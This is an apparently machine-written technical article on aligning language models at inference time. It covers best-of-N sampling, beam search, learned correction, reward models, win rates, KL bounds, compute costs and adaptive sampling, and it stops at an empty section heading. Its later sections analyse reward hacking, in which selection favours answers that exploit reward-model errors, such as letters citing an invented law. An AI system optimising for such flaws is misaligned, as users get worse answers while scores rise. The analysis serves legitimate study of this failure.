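# Best-of-N sampling, beam search and learned correction: quality, compute and latency of aligning language models at inference time

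## What inference-time alignment is, and how its quality and cost are measured

Inference-time alignment methods improve a language model's answers after its training has ended. "Inference" means running a trained model, and "alignment" here means bringing its answers closer to what people want. These methods use more computation on each request without changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A system may write several answers and keep one, discard weak partial answers during generation, or pass a finished draft to a second model for rewriting.

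The better-known way to align a model is to change its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fine-tune a model on good example answers, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, and then train the model further towards the kind of answer people chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey this method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Such training is expensive, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that a developer may have to repeat it for each new application, user population or safety requirement. It combines easily with inference-time alignment, and a model that has been through RLHF can still gain from extra computation at inference.

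*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) distinguishes two ways to use computation at inference time. In parallel scaling, a model writes several answers and the system picks one. In serial scaling, the model writes a single, much longer output. "Reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, use serial scaling.

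### How a model writes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the draw is a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

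$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. For any prompt, then, a model amounts to a probability distribution over complete answers, and each request is one draw from it.

This is why the same prompt gives different answers on different occasions. One early draw also shifts all the later probabilities: a letter that opens with an apology continues differently from one that opens with a complaint. (A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At zero the system always takes the likeliest token, and repeated sampling has almost nothing to offer.)

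The frozen model that supplies the answers is called the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an inference-time procedure as a map from the reference model's distribution over answers to the distribution of answers that users receive. On this view, selection at inference and retraining both change the distribution of answers, so the same measures apply to both.

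### The three methods on one prompt

Suppose a user types: "Write a short message asking my landlord to repair the heating."

In best-of-N sampling, the reference model generates N complete messages independently. A separate reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the message with the highest score.

Beam search selects among candidates earlier, while the message is still being written. The reference model writes several versions of the first sentence, a scoring model estimates which are likely to lead to a good message, and the system continues only from the best few. It repeats this after the next sentence. The system can therefore drop an opening that insults the landlord without generating the rest of that message.

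Learned correction starts from one finished message. A second model, the corrector, takes the prompt and the draft as input and writes a new version. For example, if the draft doesn't ask for a date, the corrector may add a request for a visit this week. The new version need not be one the reference model would have written.

### Reward models and true reward

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give a complete answer a numerical score. According to Liu and colleagues, developers often build one by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that produces a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labelled. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another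 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator chose the second answer.

To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. If two answers have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one answer scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

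The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt would leave the fit just as good, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself, and the score of a landlord letter can't be meaningfully compared with that of a poem. A selection method uses the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

A reward model's score is only an estimate of true reward, the quality people actually want, and is learned from a limited number of noisy and sometimes conflicting judgments. If the annotators preferred longer messages, the model may give its top score to a message to the landlord that contains a full page of apologies. Selecting answers that score high while their true reward stagnates or falls is called reward hacking.

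True reward is a somewhat idealised concept. Where people only compare answers, Sriraman and Block doubt that a numerical true reward exists beyond the ordering the comparisons imply. In practice, researchers substitute human ratings, a stronger model's judgments or, for problems with a checkable solution, correctness.

### Win rate

If only the ordering of answers is well defined, the average of their scores is a poor measure of success. Stretching the scale would change the average without changing a single preference. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give this as their reason for using the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a method's answer beats a comparison answer. With ties counted as half, it is

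$$W = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,y')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,y')\big)$$

where $y$ comes from the method and $y'$ from whatever it competes with. Sixty wins, ten ties and thirty losses give 65%. A method that changes nothing scores 50% against the reference model.

For answers that are either right or wrong, win rate and accuracy measure the same thing. If the reference model is right with probability $q$ and the method with probability $p$, the win-rate formula reduces to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$. Raising accuracy from 40% to 60% therefore gives a win rate of 60%, which looks modest for a large improvement.

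Two win rates are comparable only if the opponent and the judge are the same. The opponent may be the reference model or a fixed strong model, such as the version of GPT-4 used in the AlpacaEval benchmark. The choice of judge matters more. If the reward model that selected the answers also judges the comparisons, the win rate shows how well the selection worked by that model's own standard, but it cannot reveal reward hacking. Balashankar and colleagues use a separate judge in their experiments for this or a similar reason, and results without one are weaker evidence.

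### KL divergence and the objective

A method can also be judged by how much it changes. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the method's distribution $\pi$ and the reference model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The formula computes the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the method and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers the method returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A method that leaves the distribution unchanged has a divergence of zero. If a method discards the worse half of the reference model's answers and samples from the rest, each remaining answer becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

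The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over the reference model's answers instead gives an infinite divergence for the same change, because the changed model never gives half of those answers. So the formula above penalises giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, while the reversed one penalises no longer giving answers that the reference model gives.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the aim shared by most alignment methods as a trade between the two quantities:

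$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ is the price of a nat of divergence, in units of reward. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes one of two messages to the landlord, a curt one 90% of the time and a polite, precise one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2 respectively. The probability of the polite message rises to 23% at $\beta = 2$, 45% at $\beta = 1$, and 86% at $\beta = 0.5$. A message with probability zero under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

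Nobody can compute this distribution directly for a real model, because the sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer. Practical methods approximate it or use a related distribution. Gui and colleagues show that best-of-N's distribution belongs to the same wider class, in which the reference distribution is multiplied by a non-decreasing function of the reward.

### What a small KL divergence does and does not protect

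The penalty exists because a reward model scores only some of what matters. A reward model for helpful messages, for example, may not measure whether the facts in them are still correct. Beirami and colleagues argue that a small KL divergence implies that the reference model's capabilities are largely preserved, and a theorem in *TMS* (2026) gives this a mathematical basis. If the divergence on a task's prompts is $D_{\text{KL}}$, the average score on that task, graded from 0 to 1, can change by at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$. This bound is 0.2 at 0.02 nats, but it reaches 1 at half a nat and then no longer rules out any change. A sharper version of the same inequality, $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, doesn't reach 1 until 2 nats.

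Beyond that range, the case rests on experiments, and their results are mixed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a small open model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. A curve based on KL divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in how much the model forgot, and 96% in a toy experiment with image classifiers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and losses on other tasks. On one of the two datasets in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions, though each correlation rests on six data points. Where the drift occurs may also matter more than how large it is. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*,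 made failing fine-tuning runs succeed and kept the model's general abilities intact by updating only selected layers.

All of this work concerns fine-tuning, and the first two studies measure the divergence in the reversed direction. It applies only loosely to inference-time methods. These leave the weights frozen, so the model keeps what it learned in training, and an operator can switch the method off. The answers can still get worse in ways that nobody scored. KL divergence can miss such changes too. Gui and colleagues found large differences in answer length between their aligned models that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

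A KL penalty does not guarantee high true reward either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large overestimates are relatively likely, a method can reach an arbitrarily high score under the penalty with no more true reward than the reference model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case.

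### Units of cost

The simplest way to measure computation is to count the tokens that the reference model or a corrector generates and the tokens that a reward model scores. Generating a token and scoring one take different amounts of resources, even for models of equal size, because of how the hardware works.

A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel because they are available from the start. This phase is called prefill, and its speed is usually limited by the chip's arithmetic. Generating a response requires a separate pass for every token, because each new token depends on the one before. In this phase, called decode, memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, since the chip must load the model's weights again for each pass and does little arithmetic with them. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each occupies 16 gigabytes. On a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second,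 loading them takes 4 milliseconds, so a 500-token message takes at least two seconds however fast the arithmetic is. Hardware trends have widened the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Scoring a finished answer resembles prefill, because the reward model can process the whole text in parallel.

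Operators recover some of the idle arithmetic by batching, which means advancing many sequences by one token each time the weights are loaded. The limit is that each sequence needs memory of its own. To write the next token, a model consults stored vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. This store is the KV cache (the letters have nothing to do with KL divergence), and it grows with the combined length of prompt and answer. Bachkaniwala, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stream2LLM*, give its size in bytes as

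$$M_{\text{KV}} = 2\, L\, \ell\, d\, \frac{h_{\text{kv}}}{h}\, b$$

for $L$ layers, $\ell$ tokens, internal width $d$, $h$ attention heads of which $h_{\text{kv}}$ store keys and values, and $b$ bytes per number. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, this comes to 128 kilobytes per token, or about 64 megabytes for 500 tokens and 4 gigabytes for 32,000. Sequences that start with the same prompt can share the part of the cache that belongs to it. The rest they cannot share, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why the attention step stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

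Latency is the time a user waits, commonly measured as time to first token or time to completion. Time to first token depends mostly on prefill and on any hidden text that a reasoning model writes before its visible answer. Time to completion grows with every output token. Throughput is the number of requests or tokens that given hardware serves per second. Larger batches raise throughput and lower the cost of each answer, but Bachkaniwala and colleagues note that they also delay the first token. This delay matters in interactive use but not for overnight jobs, where only throughput matters.

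## Best-of-N: how selection works and how its gains grow with N

For each prompt, best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The draws are independent, so a server with enough capacity can generate all N answers at the same time. Only the reward model needs training, and an operator can add the method to almost any language model.

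Researchers usually trace Best-of-N to Stiennon et al. (2020), on learning to summarise from human feedback, and Nakano et al. (2021), on WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) describes its original role as a simple baseline for comparison with more elaborate methods. It has since become a method in its own right and a source of training data. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2 further on the winning answers.

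### The distribution of the selected answer

Beirami and colleagues use a short argument to show exactly how best-of-N changes the probability of each answer. They place all possible answers to a prompt end to end on a line from 0 to 1, ordered from lowest to highest score, and give each answer a segment as long as its probability under the reference model. Drawing one answer from the reference model is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point on the line and taking the answer whose segment contains it. With N draws, the highest-scoring answer is the one whose segment contains the rightmost of N such points.

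The rightmost point lies to the left of some position $\tau$ only if all N points do, which happens with probability $\tau^N$. So if the segment of answer $y$ runs from $F^-(y \mid x)$ to $F(y \mid x)$, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y \mid x)^N - F^-(y \mid x)^N$$

Here $F(y \mid x)$ is the chance that an answer from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y \mid x)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score.

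In an example that Beirami and colleagues use, a model gives the worst of three possible answers 30% of the time, the middling one 60% and the best one 10%. With N = 4, these shares become 0.8%, 64.8% and 34.4%. With N = 16, the worst answer practically disappears, the middling one falls to 18.5% and the best one reaches 81.5%. The middling answer gains at first because a small N is enough to avoid the worst answer but often too small to find the best.

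The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or applying any other transformation that keeps the order, does not change the result. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, the size of each score also affects the result. Best-of-N therefore suits reward models whose scores are meaningful only as a ranking.

The formula also implies that no answer can become more than N times as likely as before. When there are many answers, each with a tiny probability, best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer by about $N F^{N-1}$. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, an answer at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, and a median answer about 1/2,000 as likely.

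### The ceiling on the win rate

Suppose the reference model writes N + 1 answers to a prompt. N of them go to the best-of-N procedure and the last one serves as the comparison answer. All N + 1 come from the same distribution, so each has the same chance of scoring highest, and the comparison answer does so with probability $1/(N+1)$. Best-of-N wins in all other cases:

$$W \le \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The formula is an upper limit because the two answers sometimes tie, most obviously when they are the same text. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the win rate is at most $(N-1)\delta/2$ below this limit. For a free-form message where no wording has a probability above 0.1%, the gap is less than one percentage point at N = 16, so the formula is nearly exact. The gap can be much larger for short factual answers, because the win rate approaches $1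 - \varepsilon/2$ as N grows, where $\varepsilon$ is the reference model's probability for the best answer. If the model already replies "Paris" to a question about the capital of France 98% of the time, its win rate cannot exceed 51%, however large N is.

This calculation uses the same reward model to select the answer and to judge it. A reward model that assigned each possible text a fixed random number would also give best-of-16 a win rate of 94%, although people would like the selected answers no better than unselected ones.

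### The KL bound and why it is not an equality

The picture of points on a line gives the KL divergence as well. A single uniform point has density 1 everywhere on the line, and the rightmost of N points has density $N u^{N-1}$ at position $u$. The divergence between the two is the average logarithm of their ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)\right] = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

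The last step uses the fact that the logarithm of the rightmost point averages $-1/N$.

Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression, which many papers used as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, is only an upper bound. The calculation counts every movement of the rightmost point, including movements within a single segment, which leave the answer unchanged.

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse answer only if all N draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^N$. The true divergence is

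$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log 2 - h\!\left(\frac{1}{2^N}\right)$$

where $h(q) = -q \log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$. At N = 4 this comes to 0.46 nats, against 0.64 from the standard expression. At N = 64 it is 0.69, against 3.17. The true value can never exceed $\log 2$, because the most that selection can do is to return the better answer every time, while the standard expression grows without limit. The win rate in this example tends to 75%.

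How much this matters depends on the text. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error of the standard expression is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. That is negligible for long answers with countless possible wordings. It is large for short ones: in tests with Gemma 9B, a small model from Google, the expression was already loose at about N = 20 on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate, which requires only $\varepsilon$, here the reference model's probability for the answer that best-of-N returned:

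$$(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon} + q\left(\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}\,(1-\log q)\right)$$

Here $q = (1-\varepsilon)^N$ is the chance that N draws all miss that answer. If $N\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimate reduces to the standard expression. If $N\varepsilon$ is large, it levels off at $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as the true divergence does when the model keeps producing the same best answer. The estimate's average appears to stay above the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues found this in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases but have not proved it.

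The divergence can start rising again after it levels off. In another of their examples, the model has five possible answers and gives the best one with probability 1 in 10,000. The divergence rises quickly at small N, stays flat for thousands more samples, and rises again only when N approaches 10,000 and the procedure begins to find the best answer. Someone who tests only smaller values of N could easily mistake the first plateau for the end of the gains.

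The correction makes best-of-N look better, because published curves of win rate or reward against the standard expression overstate how far the method moves from the reference model. The true trade-off is at least as good as those curves show.

### Diminishing returns

The table below also estimates the gain in reward-model score. The two formulas above are not enough for this, which requires assuming that the scores of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution. The expected gain is then how far the highest of N scores lies above the distribution's mean on average, in standard deviations.

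| N | Win-rate ceiling | KL bound (nats) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Gain per extra answer since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.061 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.012 |

The first three extra answers add about a third of a standard deviation each, on average. From N = 16 to N = 64, each of the 48 additional answers adds about a thirtieth as much. The win rate flattens even faster. One more answer raises its ceiling by $1/((N+1)(N+2))$, which is 3.3 percentage points at N = 4, 0.33 at N = 16 and about 0.02 at N = 64.

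Raman and colleagues prove that the expected best score has diminishing returns for any distribution of scores with a finite mean, not just the bell curve. A new answer adds only the amount, if any, by which its score exceeds the best so far. Since the best score never falls as answers accumulate, the expected gain from each new answer can only shrink or stay the same.

Measured in standard deviations, most of the gain comes at small N. The benefit to a user depends on how much the answers to the prompt vary in quality. If they are all about equally good, a gain of two standard deviations may be imperceptible.

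### How close best-of-N comes to the best possible trade

For a given KL divergence, some distribution over answers has the highest possible win rate against the reference model. Gui and colleagues worked out what it is. The win rate of an answer is its percentile among the reference model's answers, so the problem has the same form as the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, with percentiles in place of scores. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{cF(y \mid x)}$ and rescales. The constant $c$ sets how far the distribution moves, and the resulting win rate and divergence are

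$$W = \frac{(c-1)e^c + 1}{c\,(e^c - 1)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{e^c-1} - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}$$

Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. The largest difference is at N = 2, where best-of-N has a win rate of 66.7% and the optimal distribution with the same divergence reaches 67.6%. At N = 16, the win rates differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Yang and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that best-of-N is asymptotically equivalent to the optimal distribution under a constraint on the divergence.

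Gui and colleagues assume in their proof that rewards are continuous, which excludes ties and dominant answers. Beirami and colleagues tested the three-answer model described above, where that assumption clearly fails. The two methods gave the answers quite different probabilities, but their curves of win rate against divergence were nearly identical.

Best-of-N also has a practical advantage over training with a KL penalty, because the choice of N bounds the divergence without anyone having to compute it. Training requires estimating the divergence using a limited number of texts, and the training process can exploit errors in that estimate.

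A comparable limit applies to the average score. For any distribution $\pi$ and any $\lambda > 0$, a standard inequality from information theory gives

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\lambda r}\right]$$

If the reference model's scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term equals $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$. Choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the bound tightest leaves

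$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\text{KL}}}$$

So the gain in score can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence, whatever the method. Beirami and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Mroueh with information-theoretic bounds of this kind for best-of-N. For scores between 0 and 1, the same inequality gives the previous section's limit of $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$ on changes in a task score. The Gaussian version does not hold for heavy-tailed scores.

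For the divergences in the table, the square-root limit is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations at N = 4, 16 and 64. Best-of-N achieves between 91% and 93% of this limit. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of answers needed for larger gains rises steeply. Doubling the gain at N = 16, from 1.77 to 3.53 standard deviations, would take nearly 3,000 answers per prompt. Raman and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Gao and colleagues, say that competing with further training may require an N as high as 10,000.

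These results concern the trade-off between quality and divergence, but best-of-N is not close to optimal in its use of computation. A simple alternative, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of the reference model's answers pass, the procedure needs $1/w$ draws on average, its win rate is $1 - w/2$, and its divergence is $\log(1/w)$. With an average of 16 draws, it wins 96.9% of comparisons, against 94.1% for best-of-16, but its divergence from the reference model is 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. At 1.84 nats, it would win only 92.0% but would need only about six draws on average. Which method is preferable depends on whether divergence or computation is more tightly limited. Rewind-and-repeat also has to generate its answers in sequence and needs a suitable threshold for each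 prompt.

### Finding a good answer and recognising it

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. A proof checker accepts or rejects a formal proof, and a test suite shows whether a piece of code behaves as specified. If the reference model solves such a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

At $p = 5\%$, the probability that at least one attempt is correct is 19% for N = 4, 56% for N = 16 and 96% for N = 64. A model that usually fails can therefore usually succeed with enough attempts, if a reliable check identifies the correct one. The improvement is much larger than the slow growth of the Gaussian gain suggests, because one correct attempt is enough. The limiting factor is coverage, the probability that the reference model gives to good answers. At $p = 0.1\%$, even 64 attempts succeed only 6% of the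 time.

Average results over a set of problems can hide this. Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 50% chance of solving any problem in one half of a test and a 0.1% chance of solving any problem in the other half. Its average success rate is 25% with one answer, 51% with 16 and 53% with 64. The curve flattens because the easy problems are nearly all solved by 16 answers, though more samples would still solve more of the hard ones.

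Without a reliable check, the system can fail to pick a correct answer even when the candidates include one. At $p = 5\%$ and N = 64, about three candidates are correct and 61 are wrong. Choosing among them at random gives an accuracy of 5%, the same as drawing a single answer.

A simple model shows how much depends on the scorer. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. The share of correct answers among those accepted is

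$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

which does not contain N. For $p = 5\%$ it is 84% if the scorer accepts 1% of wrong answers and 34% if it accepts 10%. More samples make it more likely that the scorer accepts something, but they can't raise accuracy above these values. At N = 64, the two scorers give accuracies of 82% and 34%, while the chance that a correct answer is present is 96% in both cases.

For open-ended requests such as the letter to the landlord, no exact check exists, so the reward model has to identify the good answers. Its mistakes are more harmful than those in this example, where the system chose at random among the accepted answers, because Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors, which can lower true reward.

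### Why the same N does not suit every prompt

Operators usually choose one N by testing on a sample of prompts, then use it for every request. The basic objection, given in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), is that some prompts yield a strong answer after a few samples while others need many more. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, 63 of 64 samples are superfluous. By the formulas above, two or three samples are enough if the model succeeds on 95% of attempts, but if it succeeds on 5%, all sixteen samples fail nearly half the time when N is 16.

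Raman and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 50 samples and two pass-or-fail prompts, one that the model solves 95% of the time and one that it solves 5% of the time. With 25 samples for each prompt, the expected number of solved prompts is 1.72. It rises to 1.87 if each prompt first gets ten samples and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt has no success yet, or are split evenly if neither has one. The easy prompt almost always passes within its first ten samples, so the hard one gets 40. With twice the budget, the advantage shrinks to 1.98 against 1.92, because the even split now gives the hard prompt enough samples too.

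An operator does not know in advance which prompts are hard. An earlier method (Damani et al., 2024) trains an auxiliary model to predict how much each prompt would gain from more samples. This predictor needs retraining whenever the language model, subject area or budget changes. AdaBoN instead uses scores observed during the request.

### AdaBoN step by step

AdaBoN works on a batch of prompts that share a sampling budget. In the main experiments by Raman and colleagues, each batch has five prompts and a budget of 600 samples, an average of 120 per prompt.

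1. The language model writes 90 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. This exploration takes 450 of the 600 samples.
2. For each prompt, the algorithm estimates the distribution of scores by placing a small bell curve over each of the 90 observed scores and adding the curves up. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation.
3. It simulates further draws from the estimated distribution to predict how high the best score would rise with one more answer, two more, and so on. The simulation makes no calls to the language model.
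4. It assigns the remaining 150 samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted gain from its next sample. Because returns diminish, this greedy rule is optimal if the predictions are correct.
5. The language model writes the additional answers in a second round, and the system returns the best answer to each prompt from both rounds.

Estimation and allocation took 0.08 seconds on average, while generating the answers took minutes. The method is limited to two rounds because an algorithm that reconsidered after every sample could allocate the budget better but could no longer generate the answers in parallel.

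Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on 50 batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval, with four language models and three reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each batch, they added up the best score for each prompt and recorded how often AdaBoN's total beat that of an even split of samples, counting ties as half. The median rate across batches was between 54% and 62%, depending on the pairing of models, and some batches reached 70%. Larger batches did better, presumably because they offer more chances to move samples between prompts. A simpler rule that distributed the remaining samples in proportion to the spread of the observed scores did no better than the even split. A wide spread can come from unusually bad answers, which don't make a higher best score more likely.

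The results were weaker when the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was paired with the reward model ArmoRM on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The median was 49%, and AdaBoN beat the even split on only 38% of the batches. Raman and colleagues attribute this pairing's poor results to its score distributions, in which most answers cluster near the top with a tail of bad ones below, so extra samples add little for any prompt.

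This measure can be misleading because it adds raw scores from different prompts, which are not comparable. A prompt whose scores vary widely can dominate the total and receive most of the samples. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison, AdaBoN did at least as well as the even split only 51% to 52% of the time.

Raman and colleagues' claim that AdaBoN competes with an even split of a 20% larger budget is also hard to interpret. They add up the probabilities that AdaBoN does at least as well as each even split from 1 to 240 samples per prompt. The median totals on AlpacaEval were between 148 and 153, compared with a budget of 120 samples per prompt. But ordinary best-of-120 on a single prompt would itself score more than 130, so part of the apparent saving comes from how the measure is constructed. They also did not compare AdaBoN directly with the method of Damani and colleagues. They calculated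 that this comparison would have required training 216,000 small networks.

### Deciding when to stop on a single prompt

AdaBoN depends on having several prompts at once. With a single prompt, it cannot shift samples to another prompt, so the second round always uses up the budget. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, conclude that ordinary best-of-N is strictly better here because it generates the same number of answers in about half the time. Raman and colleagues, who proposed AdaBoN, also describe it as less suitable for single prompts.

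What helps here is the option to stop early. *BEACON* (2025) describes a method that stops early if a prompt's scores are consistent and goes on sampling if they vary. Jacobson and colleagues give a formula for what further samples are worth. If the best answer so far lies at percentile $u$ of the reference model's answers, then $m$ more answers raise the expected percentile of the best by

$$\frac{m}{m+1} - u + \frac{u^{m+1}}{m+1}$$

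If the current best answer is at percentile rank $u$ (from 0 to 1), one more draw raises the expected win rate by $(1-u)^2/2$. That is 12.5 percentage points when the current best is a median answer and 0.125 points when it is at the 95th percentile. It makes sense to keep drawing as long as the expected improvement justifies the extra compute and latency.

If the distribution of scores is known and the system may stop after any draw, this rule becomes the threshold procedure described above, which has a win rate of $1 - w/2$. Matching best-of-40, which has a win rate of 40/41, requires $w = 2/41$ and therefore 20.5 draws on average, a saving of 48.75%. However, these draws happen one after another, so generation takes about twenty rounds instead of one.

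Jacobson and colleagues propose a compromise with at most two rounds. The system draws a first batch and uses its scores to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. They simulated this with stored scores from four language models and three reward models. If the exact distribution of scores is known, two rounds match the reward of best-of-40 with 25.0% fewer generations. In the realistic case, where the system has to estimate the distribution from the first batch, the saving drops to 10.1%. Counting waiting time as well as generations reduces the simulated saving to half a per cent or less if a larger batch takes no longer than a small one.

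## How reward model errors limit the useful number of samples

Most of the gains in the previous section are in reward-model score. True reward keeps up with that score only while the reward model scores the selected answers accurately, and those answers become more unusual as N grows.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Suppose that each answer's score is its true reward plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The error in a single random answer's score is as likely to be negative as positive. But the highest-scoring of N answers tends to be overrated, because a positive error helps an answer win just as high quality does. At N = 4, the winner's score is on average 1.46 points above the mean, with quality and error contributing 0.73 points each. Each contribution grows to 1.25 points at N = 16 and 1.66 at N = 64.

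So the overestimate and the true reward both grow with N. Random error of this kind halves the gain but never reverses it. True reward can fall only if the errors favour bad answers.

Suppose a reward model ranks all messages to the landlord correctly, except for the 1% that cite an invented law. People consider these the worst messages, but the reward model gives them its highest scores. It still ranks two random messages correctly 98% of the time.

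| N | Chance of returning an invented law | Win rate by the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 82% |
| 16 | 15% | 94% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 98% | 52% |
| 256 | 92% | 99.6% | 8% |

The true win rate peaks at about N = 10 and drops below 50% near N = 70. Beyond that point, a single random answer would serve the user better. If a fraction $q$ of the answers has a flaw that the reward model wrongly favors, the best N is roughly $1/\sqrt{q}$. N = 100 is therefore the best choice only if the flaw affects about one answer in 10,000. A test of the reward model on random pairs would hardly reveal a flaw that rare.

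### The 2022 measurements

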